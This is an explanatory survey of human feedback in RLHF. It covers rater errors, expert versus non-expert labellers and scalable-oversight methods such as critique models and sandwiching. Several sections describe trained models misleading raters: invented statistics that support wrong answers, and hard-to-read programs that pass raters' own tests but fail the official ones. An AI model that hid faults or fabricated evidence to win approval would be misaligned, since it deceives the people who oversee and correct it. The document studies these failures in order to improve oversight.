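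In this example, training on approval therefore rewards hiding faults more than fixing them. If 90% of the programs were already correct, the same change in f would add only 1 point. The incentive to hide faults is strongest on difficult tasks, where most outputs are wrong, and with raters who can barely tell right from wrong, because being right then earns little extra approval. Whether a model learns to hide faults or fix them also depends on which is easier for it to discover. Unlike sycophancy, hiding faults can work even if the rater doesn't like the wrong answer, as long as they miss the error.

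### An experiment with readers and programmers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF widens this gap. The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit provided the reference answers. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average.

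The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the reading task twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they watched how raters worked. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a second 7-billion-parameter model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. The raters' verdicts correlated with this reward (0.59) nearly as well as with one another (0.63), and better than with the programs' actual correctness (0.49).

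People then judged outputs from the models before and after training, using 250 questions per task. They did not know which model had produced each output. The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them. The ten programmers were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had already dropped candidates who were careless or agreed with everything.

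| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance, though "unsure" counted as a rejection. Raters were still trying after the model was trained, since readers used their full three minutes as before and programmers spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds, up from 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after the training, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

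The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but more convincingly after. The trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, which a rater cited as the reason for agreeing. Programs written after training were harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before training for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it was easier to read, and raters could see the mistake.

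In an appendix, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and raters approved wrong answers much less often than they did after training on the imperfect rewards. But overall approval rose only slightly or fell, so a developer who tracked only approval would have preferred the models that had learned to mislead. The reading model's explanations often left raters unsure because it was not rewarded for arguing well.

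### What the training code left out

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the experiment so they could build on it. They found that the trained reading model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the model had already answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

The code turned out to cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to answer each question, and it judged the text insufficient for 86 to 88% of them. This is one AI model's opinion, but GPT-4o chose the right answer at least 92% of the time when given the full story. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right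 but couldn't check it against the story. The model had little chance of raising c in the formula above, so it was left to raise approval by arguing more convincingly.

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to 50%.

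They then removed the story again but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, so most of the gain came from having the story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the drop in the original experiment must have depended on something besides the missing text, perhaps the older model.

The repair also has weaknesses. Its appendix describes accuracy rising from 36% to 70%, but guessing between two options would give about 50%. Some early answers probably didn't contain a valid choice, so part of the gain probably came from learning the format. The repaired prompts also describe a checker that marks whether each quotation appears in the story. This makes invented quotations easy to spot, but a hurried rater may not have that help.

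More importantly, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong, and nobody has tested whether this one did.

They also didn't retrain the programming model, but they found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The model may have learned to write dense programs to fit the limit, which would explain some of the loss of readability without any pressure from the raters.

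Chandna and colleagues report that the original authors defended the missing information as part of the design. They argued that real raters can't read a long article to check every answer, and that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts too. The original authors still consider the result an example of unintended deception, though they accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

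Their defence is somewhat convincing for the reward model, since real judges often lack the full text. But the judges in the earlier study they cite had other aids, and the raters in their own experiment had the passage. The defence is much less convincing for the model that had to answer the questions, because the limits of human raters don't require a developer to hide nine-tenths of a story from that model. The original paper mentioned neither decision.

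The findings about raters still hold. Whatever had gone wrong in training, capable raters with the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. But the reading experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF caused this. It shows what can happen when a model has almost no way to find the right answer and the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A developer could still create these conditions by training a model on problems beyond its ability.

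The programming result is better supported, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward was designed to resemble the raters' quick checks. But the experiment used ten raters and one small model, and the increase in the raters' errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The model's reward also came from tests, so the result is evidence about training on a shallow check more than about training on human judgements. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but they think the experiment probably exaggerates the size of the effect.

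### Faults in AI-written code

Other studies show that people miss errors in AI-written code even when the AI hasn't been specially trained to make them harder to find. In a 2022 study, Perry and colleagues gave some programmers an AI assistant. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, these programmers wrote significantly less secure code than the others and were more likely to believe it was secure. The study used an early assistant, and its participants were writing code as well as judging it.

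Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a rater's job in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result is acceptable. Some researchers hope that people can review these short checks instead of reading all of an AI model's code. Kaufman and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge whether each assertion that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for a set of short functions was correct.

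The programmers approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones, with average confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither programming experience nor familiarity with AI tools predicted who did better.

One function returned the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion looked plausible but kept repeats from the first list, so it rejected some correct results. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the problem, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion approved it. For a function about matching brackets, programmers tended to make the opposite mistake. Most caught the wrong assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one.

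Adding a plain-English comment made no overall difference to programmers' accuracy, even when the comment was exactly right. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. This matters for RLHF because chatbots usually explain their code, and a rater may judge the explanation instead of the code.

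The number of faults people miss in everyday work is harder to estimate. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed people who write scientific software. Just over half of their accounts mentioned running the AI's code to check it. Respondents' confidence in their evaluation was related to how much they trusted the tool and their own ability, but not reliably to which checks they had made.

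There are also signs that people look less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human reviewers' comments on changes to open-source AI projects. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. AI authorship therefore can't be the whole reason for the decline, and cleaner code might explain part of it.

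Two studies suggest the opposite, though neither is strong evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that programmers at one company fixed bugs 5.3 percentage points more often in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes. But they also added new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. This is reassuring about faults that come to light within a week or two, but counting bug fixes misses faults that nobody notices.

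In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Biolo, Tezza and colleagues had eight PhD students repair security flaws, sometimes with an AI assistant, and used hidden tests to check whether the flaws were gone. Two of the 16 repairs made by hand worked as intended but left a security problem, and none of the 16 made with the assistant did. This was a pilot for a larger study and far too small to settle anything, but the two flawed repairs show that people also write code that only looks fixed.

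### AI that argues better than experts

A wrong answer is more dangerous if the model can argue well for it. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 6,923 people to measure how well recent models argue. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

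The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the topics and prepare in advance. AI models still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further. The AI's lead was still 4.1 points after the debaters practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place. In a separate experiment, an AI model increased charity donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, compared with a conversation that didn't ask for money.

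The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

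However, these people were discussing policies, not working as raters. Policy questions have no correct answer, so changing one's mind about them isn't a mistake. The models had instructions to persuade, and participants earned nothing for catching false claims. A rater who is told to look for errors and paid for finding them might do better. The experiments also didn't train any model on people's reactions, so they show how persuasive models can be when asked, but not whether RLHF makes them more persuasive.

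Still, raters face some of the same conditions. A long answer gives them dozens of claims to judge in a few minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the change in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading does little to help training, because a rater's judgement enters the dataset within minutes and stays there. Limiting the length of answers might help raters find errors by giving them fewer claims to check, but these experiments measured persuasion, not error-finding.

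### When more time would help

Wen's readers had three minutes to check an argument about a passage of 5,000 tokens. People without a time limit supplied the gold labels for the same questions, so the task was within human ability and the readers mainly lacked time. People could also check much code and many factual claims if they had long enough. For example, a reviewer with a free afternoon could open the raw code behind a research paper. But *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers, quotes one who said that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code where the AI had found a serious problem.

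Raters' time is expensive, though. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts. Checking one answer to each would take 1,650 hours at three minutes per answer and 16,500 hours at half an hour. A developer with a fixed budget who wants the more careful judgements can therefore collect only a tenth as many.

More time also doesn't help a rater who keeps using the wrong method. Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. Those who caught it may have taken longer because they already suspected an error. In a follow-up where ten programmers thought aloud, people mostly looked for a counterexample after they suspected an error. Exact comments also made people spend longer on each assertion without making them more accurate.

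Some faults are easier to find with a better check than with more review time. The official APPS tests can expose in seconds a bug that a programmer missed in ten minutes. But a program can pass its tests and still be unsafe. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a benchmark in which researchers attacked AI-written server programs that worked correctly, and broke into about half of them. Training a model only to pass the tests would leave those security flaws unfixed, as would training it on a rater's approval.

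Some work is too difficult for a rater to judge even with a week to do it. Someone who has never heard of a particular kind of attack won't recognise the weakness that allows it by rereading the code, and someone without the mathematics can't find the false step in an advanced proof. They can judge only whether the work looks professional, so that is what training on their approval would improve. The graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark test people at this limit, and researchers such as Saunders and Bowman have tried to help raters judge harder work by giving them assistance from AI models.

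## Expert and non-expert raters compared

Developers can try hiring experts to judge work that other raters can't. GPQA, a 2023 benchmark by David Rein and colleagues, shows how much subject knowledge can matter. Specialists wrote difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a doctorate in the relevant field, or were studying for one, answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have given 25%. A larger panel of non-experts wouldn't reliably do better, because voting doesn't remove mistakes that many of them share.

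Few rating tasks are as hard as GPQA. Its question writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists could answer and outsiders couldn't, so the design widened the gap between the two groups. Other studies use "expert" more loosely. The term can cover a chemist judging a chemistry answer, people who only ticked a box on a platform's sign-up form, and people who have practised with the rating guidelines and received corrections. Such practice builds skill at the rating task, which is different from subject knowledge.

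Studies also differ in how they measure rater reliability. Some count how often raters match a gold label, and others how often they agree with one another or with experts. Only a few train a model on the labels and test how good it is, which is the measure that matters most for RLHF but also takes the most work.

### When non-experts are enough

In *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* (2008), Rion Snow and colleagues had non-experts on Mechanical Turk label data that experts had already labelled, for five language tasks. In one task, raters scored news headlines for emotions such as anger and joy. On average, four non-expert labels per headline matched the quality of one expert label. They also trained a simple program to predict the emotions, and it did as well with the non-experts' labels as with the experts'. They suggested that any single labeller, expert or not, has strong biases, which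 partly cancel out when many people's labels are combined.

The task suited this approach because anyone who reads English can tell whether a headline is sad, and one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Researchers in machine translation also relied on non-expert raters. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting this practice tested older systems, and that their findings may not carry over to better ones. A fluent sentence that doesn't fit the rest of the document is much easier to miss than a garbled one, which is obvious to any bilingual reader.

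In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators assess leading machine translation systems from a 2020 competition, from English into German and from Chinese into English. The professionals ranked the systems substantially differently from the competition's non-expert raters, so a choice of system based on the non-experts' ranking could have been wrong. The professionals also clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, and some automatic metrics outperformed the non-experts. However, the professionals used a stricter method, marking individual errors with the whole document in front of them, so expertise may not explain the entire difference.

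Similarly, in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer asked English teachers and Mechanical Turk raters to score stories written by people and by language models. Only the teachers' scores distinguished the human stories from the machine ones, even though the researchers had strictly screened the Mechanical Turk raters. The Mechanical Turk raters did better when they saw a human story next to a machine one. This supports using comparisons in RLHF, but seeing two answers together only helps if one is good enough to reveal the other's faults.

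Evidence that non-experts are good enough raters goes out of date as models improve. Four non-experts may still match one expert at judging the mood of a headline, but studies of clumsy translations or early machine-written stories are weak evidence of how well non-experts judge a current model's work.

### Raters who call themselves experts

Developers who need many raters can't interview all of them, so they may rely on what people say about themselves. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tested this on a small scale. Raters read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant several people, one specific person, or a general kind of person, as in "any expert worth their salt". The raters from Prolific were all native speakers of English, while the seven local students weren't but had been picked for their performance in linguistics classes.

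| Raters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 41 Prolific raters who listed English language as a skill | 68.5% |
| 25 other Prolific raters | 69.0% |
| 7 local students | 80.8% |
| The 20 best of the self-declared experts and students | 78.5% |
| Majority vote of the self-declared experts and students | 86.2% |

Claiming "English language" as a skill made no difference to raters' results. Hartmann suspects that many people didn't realize it meant linguistics. That is plausible, but a developer using the same filter would have had the same problem. The students' lead is less certain because there were only seven of them and it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which probably helped with this pronoun.

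The majority vote was more accurate than the average student but less accurate than a majority of independent raters would have been. Each comment got roughly ten votes. If raters who are right 69% of the time had made independent mistakes, spread evenly over both wrong answers, the majority should have been right about 95% of the time. On some comments, many raters must have made the same mistake. In a few cases their answer may have been reasonable. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many raters treated them as general, and Hartmann later revised the categories. This concerned only three comments, though, so it explains little of the shortfall.

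Which group is cheaper depends on how a developer handles bad labels. The self-declared experts on Prolific cost $41 per 100 labels and the students $69. Hartmann then discarded 23 of the 41 self-declared experts for poor performance, which raised their cost to $93 per 100 labels kept. If a developer keeps every label but counts only the correct ones, the self-declared experts are cheaper again, at $60 per 100 correct labels against $85 for the students. But without gold labels, the developer wouldn't know which labels were correct.

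### What training adds

An hour of training may not be enough for non-experts to rate as experts do. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 written conversations in which one person shared a problem and another tried to help. AI models, raters from online platforms and three experts answered 21 questions about the conversations, such as whether the helper validated the other person's emotions. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

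The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between platform raters and experts. The paper's results give this second figure as 0.33 and its discussion gives 0.20, but the figures for the individual questions support 0.33. In one of the four sets of conversations, the raters had received up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. On whether the helper had explored the person's experiences, these trained raters reached a kappa of 0.51 with the experts, while pairs of experts reached 0.74 to 0.84. In the other sets, averaging several raters' scores didn't close the gap either.

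Part of the gap may be harmless for RLHF. The platform raters gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and this kind of kappa counts more generous scoring as disagreement. A rater who adds a point to every score will still rank two answers in the same order.

But the platform raters also read some conversations differently from the experts. One helper wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. One platform rater agreed, another thought it validated the person's emotions, and a third thought it showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one platform rater saw validation or understanding, while no two experts split in this way. However, there were only three experts and sometimes as many as eleven platform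 raters, so a stray reading was more likely among the platform raters.

All three experts co-wrote the study, and one had trained with another, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared view of what empathy looks like.

For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) put much more work into preparing their raters. They wanted to know whether chatbots' answers in 47 language varieties read as if a native speaker had written them. The researchers struggled to agree with one another in a trial with five languages they spoke themselves. They then rewrote the prompts, broke vague ideas such as "tone" into specific points, and built a new rating tool. They recruited native speakers from the right region, tested more than 1,000 people, and trained one or two expert raters per language to correct the others and supply gold labels.

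For the category covering local expressions and manners, the share of ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84% in the five trial languages. It fell from 79% to 71% in Italian. Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from training the raters and how much from clearer questions.

Whitehouse and colleagues report very high overall agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. They also report that about 20% of pairs of ratings were at least two points apart on the five-point scale. Given the spread of their ratings, an alpha based on squared differences could hardly exceed 0.72 with that much disagreement. The 0.84 and the 20% may come from different versions of the data or of the measure, but the 0.84 should be treated with some caution.

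### Experts disagree too

GPQA's specialists got about a third of the questions in their own field wrong, or about a quarter excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Science questions have answers that somebody can eventually establish, but when experts judge the quality of a text, there may be nothing to check their opinions against.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests chatbots on health conversations, using criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is fairly narrow, such as whether the answer tells the user to seek emergency care, but physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met it. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, which partly reflects how modest the physicians' own agreement was.

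Professional copy-editors did worse on a vaguer question. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) hired copy-editors to decide whether news articles and short answers were "slop", the popular term for low-quality AI writing. The editors had a guide based on a survey of experts and had discussed it together after a practice round. Kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, which is practically chance. The formula for kappa shows what this means:

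kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The editors called 36% of the articles slop on average. Two people who each applied that label at random to 36% of the articles would agree 54% of the time (0.36² + 0.64²). At that rate, a kappa of 0.11 corresponds to 59% agreement, and a kappa of −0.12 to 48%.

The same editors agreed much more about where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor marked as faulty overlapped with passages another had marked. They gave their overall verdicts as first impressions, before marking anything, and perhaps differed in how many faults they would tolerate. The empathy experts showed a similar pattern. They agreed well on whether a helper had given practical advice (0.69 to 0.81), which anyone can point to in the text, and less well on whether the helper had communicated an understanding of the other person's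 feelings (0.26 to 0.62).

A developer will get more from experts by asking them to find specific faults than by asking for an overall verdict. If three copy-editors disagreed, treating one's verdict as the gold label would make the other two look incompetent, and the choice of expert would depend on who happened to be hired. High agreement doesn't prove that experts are right either, because those who trained together may share the same error. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that agreement depends on the task and the data, and shouldn't be read as an absolute measure of label quality.

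### When users are the better judges

In one of the four sets of conversations about personal problems, the people who shared the problems also rated how understood or cared for the replies made them feel. Kumar and colleagues could compare these ratings with those of the experts and the platform raters on six questions. The platform raters agreed more with the people who shared the problems (median kappa of 0.33) than the experts did (0.11).

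Kumar and colleagues suspect that both groups gave inflated scores out of politeness. That may be so, and two generous groups will agree with each other more than either agrees with a strict one. But a person's own account of whether a reply comforted them is more direct evidence than a professor's theory of good comforting. That account is weaker evidence that the reply was good for them, since people also like answers that flatter them.

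The right choice of raters therefore depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can stand in for the developers, judging as the developers would if they had the time. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can represent the public and have a say in how the system behaves, whether or not the developers agree. Stand-ins should think like the developers, and raters who provide evidence about facts need to know those facts. Gathering evidence about public opinion and giving the public a say both require something like a representative sample.

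OpenAI and Anthropic selected raters differently in 2022. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured applicants who agreed with them, using a flexible cut-off of 75%. Anthropic let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It selected them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the chatbot and didn't filter them by agreement. Its researchers hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as good value as a smaller one with more checking.

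Either choice can be sensible, but some combinations defeat their own purpose. A developer that wants to know what the public finds offensive, but dismisses raters who disagree with its staff, will instead learn what its staff find offensive. Testing for agreement between raters is also inappropriate in this case, because ratings should differ when the public is divided. Coyne adds that a company might advertise its raters as independent experts or representatives while controlling their judgements, and so appear less responsible for the results than it is.

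Coyne recommends splitting the rating into parts and choosing different raters for each. For an answer about chest pain, physicians could judge whether the advice is safe, and patients could judge whether they understood it and would follow it. On some questions, people without credentials have the relevant knowledge. For example, people whom a stereotype or a careless remark would hurt may notice harm that a credentialed outsider misses.

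### The price of expertise

The copy-editors earned $35 to $45 an hour and took 10 to 15 minutes per article, so each marked-up article cost roughly $6 to $11. Having an editor mark up one text of that length for each of the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $190,000 to $370,000. Marking up more texts per prompt or getting a second editor's opinion would add to that. Physicians and lawyers would presumably cost more than copy-editors.

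Whether experts are worth their higher price depends on the kind of error they remove. Under the formula by Chowdhury and colleagues for random errors, a developer needs four times as many labels from raters who are wrong 30% of the time as from raters who are wrong 10% of the time. An expert who reduces errors by that much is therefore worth up to four times the price per label. If the expert charges ten times as much, it is cheaper to buy more labels from non-experts. This comparison holds only for random errors, because more non-expert labels would not correct a mistake that most non-experts share, as on a hard GPQA question.

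Some developers have been shifting towards specialists. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off at least 500 data labellers. The company said it would put less emphasis on generalists and expand its team of specialist "AI tutors" tenfold. HealthBench's use of 262 physicians is another sign of this shift, although they wrote and checked a test rather than giving feedback for training. Neither example shows that specialists' labels produced a better model, and developers publish little about what they pay for such labels.

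### Do experts' labels train better models?

GPQA, HealthBench and the studies of translation, stories, empathy, pronouns and slop measure how well people judge something, but none compares a model trained on experts' judgements with one trained on non-experts'. Snow and colleagues made that comparison and found that non-experts' labels worked about as well, but they trained only a small program that scored the emotions in headlines.

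*MENLO* comes closest to present-day RLHF. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an AI judge on their raters' scores and used it as the reward model to retrain a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B. Native speakers of ten languages preferred the retrained chatbot's answers 55.7% of the time and the original's 35.2%, and rated the rest as ties. Carefully prepared raters can therefore produce labels that improve a chatbot. But the researchers used the trained experts' scores where they had them and the average of the other raters' scores elsewhere, so the result doesn't show how much the experts contributed.

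A direct test would have experts and non-experts label the same pairs of answers, fit a reward model to each set of labels, and train a copy of the same chatbot against each reward model. The people judging the two chatbots would need to be chosen as carefully as the raters, because experts might well prefer the chatbot trained on expert labels and ordinary users the other one. The test should therefore also include questions with checkable answers.

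## Helping people judge work they could not judge alone

Hiring experts helps only as long as some experts can judge the work. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided, ideally even when models are better than people at most of what a task requires. The help usually comes from another AI model or a second copy of the same one. That model can also be wrong, so these methods work only if checking its help is easier than checking the work itself.

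These methods are also hard to test, because if nobody can judge the work, nobody can tell whether the method succeeded. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people use the method to try to get good answers out of the model, and experts are involved only in grading the results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people without medical training trying to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor.

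### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues tried perhaps the simplest method, letting people chat with a 52-billion-parameter model however they liked. Some participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. Others had five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. The model often got such questions wrong.

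| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. Participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic, and to ask it for quotations they could look up in the story.

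But the experiment was small and made oversight easier than it would be in practice. Each task had five participants, and the researchers excluded the best one because that person did better alone than the model did. This fit the sandwiching design, but it also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer won't have this feedback.

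The help also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. When the combined vote had the highest confidence on the scale, it was wrong 19% of the time. A developer who kept only the labels with the highest confidence would therefore keep many false ones.

### Having a model point out the faults

A rater who questions a model has to know what to ask. A model can instead write a critique of the answer. It reads the question and the answer and lists possible faults, often quoting the relevant passages. The rater checks each criticism, ignores any that are wrong and then judges the answer.

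A critique written by a model should help people judge work if a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this seems true. A program should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. The critic model points out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. Many programmers wouldn't have thought of this, but they can confirm it by imagining a folder called "/safedir2".

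In an early test, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had raters look for flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some raters were shown eight criticisms from a model. In one set of summaries, the writers had planted a flaw that was hard to detect, which raters found 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% without them. Raters who saw the criticisms also found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for raters who didn't, and gave them an average score of 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6.

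Raters might have believed whatever the critic wrote, so the writers of the misleading summaries also checked whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from raters with help and 73% of those from raters without it. The proportion barely changed, but raters with help made more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

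McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI later studied critiques of code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them, then to rank critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell whether a critique identified them. The researchers trained a model called CriticGPT on these rankings with ordinary RLHF.

CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, the model also reported more bugs that didn't exist than contractors did. Contractors who worked with the model were more thorough than those who worked alone.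 They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone, but more than contractors without help.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases lowered the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. Part of this gap may come from selection rather than from the critique's effect on people, because people in the first group saw only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. That selection is still useful to a developer who wants to find bad labels.

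Whether critiques improve training depends on how they change both the rate at which raters approve wrong programs and the rate at which they reject correct ones. In the earlier example, a rater approves 80% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones, so a model that turns a wrong program into a correct one raises its chance of approval by 40 percentage points. If critiques cut approval of wrong programs to 20%, but invented bugs in the critiques also cut approval of correct programs to 60%, the reward for getting a program right is still 40 points, even though the rater catches many more bugs.

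Confirming a flaw isn't always easy, either. Kaufman and colleagues asked programmers to judge only one short assertion at a time, and the programmers approved about half of the wrong ones. A criticism is also a short claim about code, and a rater who doesn't know the relevant library may be unable to check it.

When a critic model finds no flaws, the work may still be unsound. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could explain what was wrong. They found no clear sign that the second ability caught up with the first as models grew, so a model may detect a flaw without being able to describe it. Raters who all use the same critic will also tend to miss the same faults, so their errors become a shared bias instead of being independent. McAleese and colleagues warn of this risk, but they didn't train a chatbot on labels from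 assisted raters, which would have shown whether the benefits outweigh it.

### Splitting the work into parts

A rater who can't check a whole program may be able to check it in pieces. A person or a model divides the task, and divides the parts again until each one is small enough to judge. Models then do the small tasks, the rater judges the results, and a model combines them into a larger result. When judging the combination, the rater assumes the parts are correct. Two proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, extend this over several generations of models. In both, people use models they trained on easier tasks to help supervise the next model on harder ones.

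In 2021, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues at OpenAI split the task of summarising a whole book into smaller steps. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, so that a rater could judge a step without having read the book. But a letter in chapter 2 may matter only because of what happens in chapter 30, and a rater checking the summary of chapter 2 has no reason to object if it leaves the letter out.

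Programs can fail in the same way. Suppose one part of the delivery program lists all the streets in a town, and another finds the shortest route through them. A rater could check each part and correctly find that it does its job. But the second part treats every listed street as two-way, so the program sends vans the wrong way down one-way streets. Somebody also has to check whether the parts work together, and that may be the hardest thing to judge.

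Small errors in judgement also add up. If a rater wrongly rejects 5% of sound parts, a program with ten sound parts passes every check only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A more lenient rater would reject fewer sound parts but miss more real faults.

There is little direct evidence on how well people judge work that they see only in parts. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study found it useful to ask the assistant about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation, which exposed contradictions in its answers. But those exam questions were already divided into four options, whereas someone would have to divide a delivery program into parts first.

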